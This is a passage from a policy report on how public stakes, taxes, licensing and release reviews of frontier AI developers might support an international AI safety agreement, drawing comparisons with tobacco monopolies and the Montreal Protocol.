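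Gilmore, Fooks and McKee reviewed the literature on tobacco privatisation in 2011 and found that selling state tobacco monopolies to private owners tended to increase smoking. The new owners advertised more, distributed better, cut prices and lobbied harder against controls. In the 1990s, Chaloupka and Laixuthai had found a similar effect after American trade pressure opened the cigarette markets of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand. They estimated that people there smoked nearly 10 per cent more in 1991 than they would have if the markets had stayed closed.

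However, these studies measure the effects of competition and marketing as much as ownership, and they don't show that a government with a tobacco company passes better health laws. The countries' laws differ widely. Thailand banned advertising in 1992, became the first country in Asia to require plain packaging, and pays for health promotion with a surcharge on tobacco and alcohol. Its adult smoking rate fell from 32 per cent in 1991 to about 17 per cent in 2021. China's fell only from 28 per cent in 2010 to 24 per cent in 2022. But Japan's also fell steeply, from about 28 per cent in 2003 to 17 per cent in 2019, with much weaker laws than Thailand's. Government ownership can exist alongside strong or weak tobacco control, and smoking rates also depend on many other things.

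The size of the financial interest may explain more than its form. China's tobacco industry paid about 1.5 trillion yuan in taxes and profits in 2023, mostly in taxes, which was around 7 per cent of government revenue. If the government sold the state tobacco company, it would still lose a lot of tax revenue when people stopped smoking. In the worked example with two racing states, a tax and a stake likewise had the same effect on a government's incentives. Separating the shareholder from the regulator doesn't remove that interest, because the finance and health ministries belong to the same cabinet.

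In one way, a frontier developer would create a stronger conflict of interest than a cigarette company, because many governments believe that AI protects them from a rival and none believes that about its tobacco monopoly. The conflict would be weaker in another way, because a developer could follow safety rules and still make a great deal of money, whereas tobacco control succeeds when the product disappears. The rule about delegations would also be awkward to copy, since most governments still depend on AI developers for much of what they know about frontier models, while health ministries can negotiate on tobacco without the industry's help.

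### Which instrument has the best record

Licensing production, backed by limits on trade with non-members, has the best record. The Montreal Protocol took this approach, and it is the only one of the five regimes for which there is good evidence that it solved the problem it addressed. Its licensing also needed money for poorer countries and independent measurement to work. Taxes with a backstop come next. They gave reluctant countries an unusually good reason to join, but the largest player obtained an exemption within five years. Licensing without trade limits, as under the FATF, has been more reliable at getting laws passed than at getting results. The case for public ownership as a way to keep an agreement is the weakest. Germany's position in Urenco suggests that a government can get the important powers without ownership. In tobacco, the effects of public ownership vary by country,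 and the evidence doesn't support the fear that a public owner always regulates leniently.

This ranking is less reliable than it looks, because people tend to remember and study regimes that lasted. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to correct for this by reviewing 224 studies of treaties of every kind. They concluded that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, with trade and finance as the main exceptions. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design they found that seemed likely to improve results. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom pointed out in 1996 that governments also tend to join agreements that require little more than they already planned to do, so high compliance can mean that a treaty required little change.

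The choice of cases affects the absolute results most. Montreal shows that combining national licences with an international trade rule can work, but it doesn't give us reason to expect that the next such combination will. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also required states to pass national prohibitions, but it had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union built an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. Someone who studied that treaty instead of Montreal would rate national prohibitions very differently.

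The choice of cases also distorts the ranking of the instruments, though probably by less. The example for licensing is the most successful environmental treaty, while the examples for ownership are a famous leak and the cigarette trade. Sweden's state alcohol shops would show ownership in a better light, since most researchers credit them with keeping drinking down, although no international agreement depends on them. The finding about enforcement fits best with the wider evidence. Montreal's trade ban, the minimum tax's backstop and the FATF's lists all made non-compliance expensive for most countries. The tobacco convention has nothing comparable, so each government that owned a tobacco company decided how seriously to take it. All three measures were much weaker against the most powerful states, which are the ones an AI agreement would need first.

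## What public stakes and taxes on AI firms have shown so far

The record for AI is far shorter than for uranium or tobacco, and little of it concerns the companies that a safety agreement would have to cover. Since August 2025, the US government has bought stakes in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum-computing firms, and has charged for chip sales to China. It has announced no stake in a frontier AI developer. Senator Sanders's bill and OpenAI's offer of shares would change that, but both were still proposals in late November 2026.

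### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares in Intel, which designs and manufactures processors, at $20.47 each. The total was $8.9 billion for 9.9 per cent of the company, funded with money the government had already promised Intel. According to Intel, $5.7 billion came from grants awarded but not yet paid under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme for making military chips.

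The US government's Intel shares gave it very little power. It has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters, so its shares strengthen the existing management. If other shareholders wanted Intel to track where its AI chips end up and the board opposed them, the government's 9.9 per cent would normally count against the proposal, which would then need more than 55 per cent of everyone else's votes. TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* quotes Intel's warning that the holding "reduces the voting and other governance rights of stockholders".

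The deal also cancelled the conditions the government had attached to an earlier $2.2 billion in grants, including a right to reclaim money and a share of certain profits. For a safety agreement, a grant with conditions might have been more useful than shares without rights, because a government can make inspections a condition and take the money back if the company refuses them.

One term of the Intel deal could be worth copying. The government holds a five-year warrant to buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share, but can use it only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 per cent. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, a Wall Street Journal tally, valued the government's existing shares at about $41 billion, or roughly $95 each. At that price, the warrant would cost Intel's other shareholders about $16 billion if the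 government used it. A frontier developer could grant a similar warrant that took effect if it exceeded an agreed limit on training. But a government holding that warrant would profit from the breach, so an international fund would be a better holder.

The government's stake in Intel peaked at $61 billion, then fell sharply to $41 billion, which is still more than four times what the government paid. There is no evidence that the stake has affected AI safety or relations with China. It would be surprising if it had, since Intel doesn't train frontier models and the government can't direct the company.

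### A share of chip sales to China

In the same month, Nvidia and AMD, the main American designers of AI chips, agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. A few weeks later, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a rule requiring the payment. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's licensed chip, the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025. Fifteen per cent of that is $7.5 million, less than a thousandth of what the government put into Intel. The 25 per cent import tariff on chips bound for China followed in January 2026.

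Both charges raise money without giving the American government any say over what Chinese buyers train. They also give the Treasury a reason to keep granting licences, though there is only slight evidence on whether this influences policy. The government tightened its chip rules in November 2026 even though it earned money from chip sales, but Bessent also said he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports. The government could have made either decision without the revenue.

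The H20 episode is more informative about diplomacy. Washington offered chips at a price, and Beijing told its companies not to rush to buy them. That is discouraging for any plan to use access to chips to draw China into an agreement. But the H20 was a deliberately weakened product, and China might respond differently to an offer of the best chips.

### Forty-one companies and an unfinished defence bill

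Intel was the first large purchase in a growing portfolio. The Cato Institute counts 41 companies in which the second Trump administration has acquired or sought a stake. When Cato published its breakdown, 15 of the deals had closed, four had partly closed, and 22 had only been announced. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* uses the same count, so its title overstates what the government owns. Even a closed deal may give the government only a warrant. Cato also excludes some investments, such as a Pentagon stake in a gallium project at an Alcoa refinery in Australia, because the government invested in the project rather than in Alcoa.

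The Journal's tally of announced deals had reached 43, including 14 in semiconductors, at least 16 in metals and other materials, and nine in quantum computing, among them a $1 billion commitment to IBM. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, put the total at around $30 billion. Its senior fellow Jonathan Hillman complained that the portfolio has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". That would be a problem for diplomacy as well as returns, because no single official could promise a foreign government how Washington would use its shares.

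The most relevant deal for AI may be Japan's Nippon Steel's 2025 purchase of U.S. Steel, in which the American government obtained a golden share with a veto over plant closures and some other decisions. That September, according to press reports, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told U.S. Steel he would use the veto to stop it from ending steel processing at a plant in Illinois, and the company dropped its plan. The government owned no ordinary shares, but it changed the company's plans within weeks because the contract gave it a veto over that kind of decision. A golden share in a frontier developer could include a veto over large training runs, but forcing a company to stop its main business would meet more resistance than making it keep a plant open.

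The legal basis for many of these deals is weak. Mueller (2026) reported in *Congress rejected Pentagon office’s equity power* that Congress had told the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which finances defence suppliers, that it lacked the authority to seek equity stakes. Intel listed as a risk that a branch of government might find its deal unauthorised or void. A foreign partner would have reason to hesitate before relying on powers that rest on such deals.

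Section 1051 of the Senate's annual defence bill would give the office that authority and a dedicated account. These would not be for stakes in AI developers. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, reported that the Senate panel behind the bill also wanted safeguards on the investments, an oversight board and regular briefings. Section 1053 would give the Pentagon 30 days to send the defence committees the unredacted terms of its past debt and equity deals.

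None of this is law yet. The House narrowly passed its version in July 2026, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version that month to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and take control in January. They have promised to scrutinize the Pentagon's investments closely, so section 1051 could easily disappear or return with stricter conditions.

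### Public shareholders in other countries

Public bodies outside the United States already own parts of frontier developers. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund and Singapore's GIC have invested in Anthropic. France's public investment bank holds shares in Mistral, the leading French developer. Several Chinese city governments have invested in Zhipu, one of China's main model developers.

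None of these investors is widely known to have used its shares to slow a project or demand a safety test. Three of the countries, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Singapore, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Their holdings are a small real-world example of the cross-holdings in the two-state model above, but they were American partners before they bought the shares. No comparable holdings connect American and Chinese developers, where they would most reduce the incentive to race.

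China's government has also used a small stake to gain a formal role inside a developer. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and trains some of China's most capable models. The stake came with the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. This gives the Chinese government more formal access than the American government gets from its 9.9 per cent of Intel. Observers generally connect the ByteDance stake with control of online content, and there is no public evidence that the director has dealt with AI safety.

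### Offers from OpenAI and Anthropic

In April 2026, OpenAI called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In a paper quoted in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026), the company said the fund could invest in "diversified, long-term assets", including AI companies and the firms that use their products. By June, the administration was discussing a stake in OpenAI. Thubron, citing the news site NOTUS, wrote that the talks centred on companies giving up shares voluntarily and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had first raised the idea with Trump in 2025. Anthropic was reportedly not involved.

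Later reports put the offer at 5 per cent of OpenAI, worth nearly $43 billion at its $852 billion valuation. According to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*, Altman wanted Google, Meta, Anthropic and other American developers to contribute the same share. The fund would resemble Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. None of the other companies had said whether it would take part.

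Trump has been enthusiastic but vague about public stakes in AI companies. In June he told reporters that he had discussed giving the public "pieces" of the companies, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in ARY News' *Trump administration explores taking an equity stake in OpenAI* (2026). "It would make 'em rich", he said (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Officials had not settled the details when Chen (2026) covered the talks in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, and no deal had followed by late November. By then Trump was talking about Nvidia. He said he would have "loved" a stake but didn't want to be sued, then told the New York Post it was "probably not too late", according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026).

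The public case for these deals has been about sharing wealth, and press accounts contain no mention of access to safety tests or a veto over training. A 5 per cent holding with ordinary votes would rarely be enough to block a decision anyway. The income would also be small. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, $43 billion would yield about $2.1 billion, or roughly $6 for each American.

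In 2025 Anthropic published a list of policy options for a time when AI disrupts the economy, including national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. In October 2026 it announced a different kind of fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would hold some of the company's own shares. Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, reported for Reuters that Anthropic would wholly own the fund. It would start with 5 per cent of the shares if stockholders approved. The board could then add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic has not disclosed.

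If Anthropic's value quadrupled from the baseline, the fund could reach 17 per cent if each step is a rise of half the baseline value, or 11 per cent if each step is a 50 per cent rise on the previous one. Anthropic would decide how to spend the money, and no government would gain a vote or a right to information. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary, so the fund probably won't change who controls the company either.

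Anthropic's fund could be of some use to an international agreement, although it isn't a public stake in the sense used here. Anthropic has said the money might go to nonprofits or in "direct distributions to specific populations", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Stock To A New 'Public Benefit' Fund*. That description doesn't limit the money to Americans, whereas OpenAI's proposal is for citizens. A company could share benefits with poorer countries in this way without waiting for Congress. But it could also change its priorities, and a government could not credibly promise another state money it doesn't control.

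### The Sanders bill

Senator Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act goes much further. It is the only one of the American proposals that treats public shares as a way to control AI development. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, he introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 and said that the public "must have the ability to slow [AI] down".

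The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. Each would have 90 days to make a one-time transfer of half its equity, and companies that reached the threshold later would have 90 days from then. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days of enactment, and the public would own half of the AI business. Three months looks far too short for Google, which has built AI into its search engine. Separation might help inspectors, though, because an AI company with its own accounts and data centres is easier to examine than one division of a conglomerate.

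The fund would belong to the public, and an Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run it. The president would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would have a chair, a vice chair and one member each for labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety, with no more than four members from the same party. It would vote the fund's shares under a mandate to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the fund's solvency.

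The bill also tries to prevent leakage. A company that moved its legal home abroad would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or if most of its shareholders remained the same. Those rules would stop a company from avoiding the tax by moving only on paper, but they would not cover a new company that foreigners or departing American engineers founded abroad.

The fund's estimated $7 trillion would be nearly half the combined holdings of about 100 major sovereign wealth funds, according to figures in the U.S. Senate summary. The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, or $350 billion, to fund the promised payment of more than $1,000 per American. If it had to sell shares to raise that money, as Avi-Yonah expects of such a fund, its stake in each company would fall to 47.5 per cent after the first year and about 30 per cent after ten, reducing its voting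 power. The commission could avoid this by making the companies pay dividends, but that would take cash away from research, including safety research.

A more basic problem for an international agreement is that the commission would be independent of the president, who negotiates such agreements. The president could sign a limit on training, and the commission could then decline to use its votes to enforce it. The commission could also slow American companies when no other country had agreed to anything, and its mandate contains nothing about foreign commitments. A clause requiring it to vote for compliance with any agreement the United States had joined would solve part of this. A licensing agency with the same requirement could enforce compliance without owning half the industry.

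The revenue threshold would also be a poor fit for a safety agreement. A laboratory that trained a very large model and sold nothing would fall outside the bill, while a data-centre company that trained no models could lose half its equity.

### Taxes on AI use and computation

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a tax that would give the government about 3 per cent of the revenue from each use of a model. People call this a token tax, after the fragments of text that models process. Anthropic's list of options that year also included taxes on tokens or computation. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have considered such taxes as a possible source of revenue if AI erodes wages, which most governments tax heavily.

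No national government had adopted a tax specifically on tokens or computation by the end of 2025. More than thirty American states instead exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax to attract investment, as the models of tax competition predict.

A tax on revenue would do little for a safety agreement beyond raising money, because invoices don't show what a company is training or how it uses an unreleased model internally. A tax on computation would give the government more information. Suppose it charged 10 cents for every 10^18 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would owe $10 million, a small addition to computing costs that would probably exceed $100 million. The charge would barely slow companies down, but the government would know about the run. Companies would have a reason to under-report, so inspectors would still need to check the meters that record computing use.

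The Sanders bill would provide information more cheaply by requiring anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI goods or services to report the purchase to the tax authority. If that covered rented computing power, the reports would give officials a list of the organisations able to train large models. Safety officials could see it only if Congress allowed it, because American law keeps tax returns confidential even from most other agencies.

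The closest evidence on how taxing AI firms affects diplomacy comes from taxes on digital services. Canada passed a 3 per cent tax on the digital revenue of large technology companies, most of them American. It dropped the tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it. A country that taxed American AI companies on its own could expect similar treatment. An internationally agreed tax that the United States also applied would probably be safer, although the American exemption from the global minimum tax suggests that even agreed taxes aren't secure.

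### What an agreement could use

The measures differ a good deal in what they would add to an agreement between states.

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Power over an AI project | Information for the government | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | In place | None | None from the shares | $41 billion in shares, not committed to any agreement |
| Charge on chips for China | In place | None | Volume and value of sales | 25 per cent of the chips' value |
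| OpenAI's 5 per cent offer | Under discussion | Very little | No rights reported | About $2.1 billion a year for Americans |
| Anthropic's fund | Announced, needs stockholder approval | None for governments | None | At the company's discretion |
| Sanders bill | Introduced in the Senate | Half the votes, at first | Through directors and buyers' reports | About $350 billion a year for Americans |
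| Tax on computation | Idea | None | Computing use by company | Depends on the rate |

Money is the easiest of these to supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has a regular budget of somewhat over €400 million a year. The payout from 5 per cent of OpenAI would be roughly four times that. Governments could afford AI inspectors without any new stake or tax, so the need for money is a weak argument for either.

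AI shares would also be an unreliable way to fund an inspectorate. The US government's Intel holding lost about a third of its peak value in a few weeks. Shares in frontier developers might fall just as sharply when states agreed to limit training, which would reduce the inspectorate's funding just as its work began. A fixed contribution from each government, or a fund that sold its AI shares early and bought other assets, would be more dependable.

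Sharing benefits abroad needs much larger sums, which a public stake might help provide. One per cent of the Sanders fund's annual payout would be $3.5 billion. Under the bill, however, the money would go to raising living standards in the United States, and a senator seems unlikely to campaign for giving some of it to people abroad in exchange for a training limit.

### Investor and regulator

Most critics of public stakes worry about conflicts of interest. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee between companies. He said a referee with money on one team causes "a whole host of problems". The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, quoted by Cato, asked who would get a contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, saw the popular appeal of Sanders's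 idea but warned that it could cause corporate and government interests to fuse faster.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two latest models. In the same month, officials were discussing shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. The government owned neither company, but if it had already held 5 per cent of OpenAI, it would have stood to gain from restricting Anthropic, and even a well-founded order would have looked self-interested. Altman's plan for equal contributions from every American developer would remove most of this reason to favour one company. The government would still have a reason to favour American developers over foreign ones, which is the bias that would matter to a treaty partner.

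A government stake in Nvidia could similarly complicate export-control decisions about the company's foreign sales, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) noted. The difficulty is greater because Trump himself owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to CBS News. The White House says that independent institutions manage his investments. DeHaven replied that the appearance alone is a problem.

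Supporters have two standard answers, a ring-fenced fund and non-voting shares. Non-voting shares are a poor answer where safety is the aim, because they leave the government with a financial interest but no voting power. A ring-fenced fund is better, provided that its managers have no say in regulation. Norway's oil fund goes further by investing only outside Norway, so its returns depend little on how the government treats domestic firms. The Sanders commission would have no such separation, because the same seven people would be responsible for both public safety and the fund's solvency. They would have to choose between the two when a dangerous model was also valuable.

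A golden share seems better for safety, but it pays voters nothing, and the political appeal of the current proposals depends on payments.

It is also unclear how much shares matter to an administration willing to pressure companies informally. Days before announcing the government's stake in Intel, Trump called for the company's chief executive to resign, and the chief executive then agreed to the deal. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him. CBS News described the White House's role as instrumental, though the government owned no Nvidia shares. Such pressure gets results, but a treaty partner can't inspect it or count on the next president to use it for the same purpose.

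### Incumbents, China and foreign distrust

Another objection is that public stakes would protect the companies that are already large. A government that owned 5 per cent of today's leading developers would lose money if a newcomer displaced them, and officials might be tempted to rescue a failing developer. When the OpenAI talks became public, a former Microsoft employee, Dare Obasanjo, called them the groundwork for a bailout. The Sanders bill would forbid the fund to use its money to bail out AI companies, which addresses part of this objection. OpenAI's idea of a diversified fund would help too, since the public would also own shares in the newcomers and in the firms that buy from them.

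The Sanders tax might put newcomers at a disadvantage. Suppose a start-up worth $9 billion wants to raise $1 billion. Investors would normally get 10 per cent of the company. If they expect it to cross the $200 million threshold soon and hand half its equity to the public, they will ask for 20 per cent, because the tax would halve their stake. Established companies would already have paid the tax and could raise money on normal terms, as long as investors believed it would not be repeated.

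The same calculation supports the argument that heavy taxes would make the United States lose ground to China. More expensive capital means fewer data centres, and Chinese developers would not pay the tax. Supporters can reply that a tax in shares takes no cash from the companies, and that China's developers have grown with public investors among their owners. The second reply is weakened by the fact that Chinese public funds mostly put new money in, while the Sanders bill would take half the equity without payment. Nobody has measured how any of these policies would affect the American lead. The Intel deal doesn't help answer that question, because Intel received money from the government.

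If the aim is to slow down, losing ground is partly intended, and the objection is that only one side would slow. An international agreement would answer that objection, but a share tax without one would not. The Sanders bill does not make the commission's power to block training depend on similar restraint abroad, but Congress could add that condition.

The best-supported objection to public stakes is that they create distrust abroad, and the evidence comes from American reactions to China. After a state-backed purchase of just 1 per cent of ByteDance's subsidiary became widely known in 2021, Senator Marco Rubio cited it in a call to ban TikTok, treating the company as an arm of the Chinese government. If the American government held half of OpenAI's votes, the Chinese government, and even the French, would probably not see the company as an ordinary business. Foreign customers might also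 worry about being cut off, although the order against Anthropic showed that Washington can do that without owning a share.

A stake could in principle also reassure a rival country, if it gave the government information that the government then shared with that rival. The government would need information rights, which the Intel deal lacks, and a duty to share what it learned, which none of the proposals contains. So far there is no public sign that China's negotiators have treated any American stake or tax as a reason for or against an agreement on AI safety.

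## What licensing, release reviews and export conditions have shown so far

China, the European Union and the United States all let companies train frontier models without asking permission. Most of their rules require companies to test models, publish safety plans or report incidents. These rules give officials information but rarely let them stop something before it happens. The main exceptions are China's approval of chatbots before launch and an American order of June 2026, which for 18 days made Anthropic get a licence before any foreigner could use two of its models.

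### How close the rules come to licensing

Outside China, the European Commission has the strongest standing powers over frontier models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing a model itself, ordering the developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, taking the model off the EU market.

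Under the EU AI Act, a developer doesn't need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Act also excludes most research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Enforcing an agreement that limited training, or a company's internal use of its own models, would therefore require powers the Commission mostly lacks.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so the state can learn about models that are never sold. Any developer above the compute threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious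 injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses similar thresholds and a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois also has a law on frontier developers.

A company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion under the AI Act, but at most $1 million per violation in California.

China's system is the closest to a licence. Companies must complete the security assessment for public generative AI services mentioned earlier and file each service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. They wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so in practice acceptance is an approval. Under a national standard, they prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample. By March 2025 the regulator had accepted 346 services, so approval before release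 can evidently work on a large scale without stopping an industry. But the tests mostly concern content, such as political subversion and discrimination, and the rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public.

Federal review in the United States is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

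The Trump administration finished its framework for testing AI models in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still confidential a month later. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results, or even say whether one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman did say OpenAI had submitted its Astra model.

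The process may not be fully voluntary in practice. De Mooy, a policy consultant, argued in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that developers probably took part because resisting would have been worse for them than complying. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. A company that expects an export ban if it refuses has less choice than the text of the order suggests, but that expectation creates no obligation that a foreign government or a court could enforce.

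The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 added promises about how companies govern themselves, covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. Trump called it morally binding, but it isn't legally enforceable.

Anthropic has asked for more than this and has drafted a federal bill. In July 2025 it proposed requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and test results, with thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or equipment. It went further in June 2026, when its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. That would be a form of licensing, or at least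 a power of veto.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators and blamed it for a wave of state laws that hurt start-ups. Compliance does cost a small company proportionately more, though revenue thresholds exempt most start-ups. The opposite worry, that a company would write rules it already meets, seems harder to answer, and an international agreement would have the same problem if it copied those rules. The other bills before Congress include the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which, according to De Mooy, would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems.

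| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Authority | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | Fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the EU market |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; the fullest duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan, report critical incidents | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | $1 million per violation |
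| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| China's generative AI rules | A public service able to influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and file before launch | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service |
| US order of June 2026 | Classified test of cyber ability | None; companies may offer access for up to 30 days | NSA decides which models the framework covers | None |
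| White House Accord | A company's signature | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | None with legal power | None |

### Where one review could serve several countries

A developer could already use much of the same safety work in the EU, California and New York. Once New York's law takes effect, all three laws would cover a company with $2 billion in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Each requires the company to describe how the model could cause large-scale harm and what it is doing about it, so one set of tests of whether the model could help with bioweapons or cyberattacks could support all three filings. If the company used only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the EU's rules on systemic risk would apply but the state laws would not. If it used 3 × 10^26 FLOP but had $300 million in revenue, it would face the EU's full rules but only a shorter list of requirements in California.

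Differing definitions of harm are harder for companies to handle than differing thresholds, where a company can meet the strictest one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, who found that California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterpart in EU law. A company might therefore have to report an incident in one place but not the other. Gomez and colleagues also found no duty to report near misses, which a government would need to hear about if it wanted to warn its rival about a runaway agent.

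California's law partly addresses duplicate reporting by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting rule in place of the state's own. An international agreement could extend this to foreign reviews. California couldn't promise that by itself, because the US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires the consent of Congress for other binding agreements with foreign powers. The state laws also may not survive, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI rules in court.

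Whether EU rules will shape models sold elsewhere is disputed. Schwab and colleagues report Christoph's argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full paperwork, so Europe's standards stay in Europe. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, which makes a separate version for each market expensive. Both can be right, because a developer can easily withhold a risk report from other countries but would find it expensive to remove a trained-in safeguard from the models it sells there.

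Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than any threshold. The NSA could perhaps share its classified tests with close intelligence partners such as Britain, but it is unlikely to share them with China. The tests also cover only cyber ability, so a foreign regulator would learn nothing from a pass about biological weapons or loss of control. Secrecy limits what Bessent could offer in the exchange of testing practices he expects with China. His department helped to design the American framework, but he can't show China the classified tests, which are the most relevant part.

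De Mooy proposes a way around this that would suit an international agreement. Export rules on encryption have long included a public key length that triggers control, while officials have kept their assessment methods secret. If Washington published a trigger for AI review in the same way, other governments could adopt it without seeing the tests. They would then agree on which models need review, though they would still have to trust each other's results.

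China's reviews would currently be of little use to anyone else, because a model can pass a test for political content and still help to write malicious code. The European Commission may be the most useful link between the United States and China. American developers sell to Europeans, and Chinese developers release models that Europeans can download, so the AI Act can require safety documents from both if their models are large enough.

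Some joint testing already happens without any legal duty. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers on Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Britain's part in the testing gave it no say when the US government cut off British users, along with everyone else, days after the launch.

### Rules in twenty middle powers

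Any wider agreement would also have to use the laws of countries with no frontier developer. In an August 2026 working paper, Schwab and colleagues mapped those laws in twenty jurisdictions: the EU, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. By outside estimates, no developer in these jurisdictions, including France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

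Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They ignored news reports and summaries. For each jurisdiction they looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models or checking claims about them, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a confirmed absence only when a completed search found nothing, and sent their findings on each jurisdiction to an outside expert. They used AI tools to help extract much of the material.

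Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. Eleven have provisions in all four, though only five have more than one in each. But only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions target what someone does with a system almost four times as often as what the system can do, so officials usually can't enforce them until someone has misused a system.

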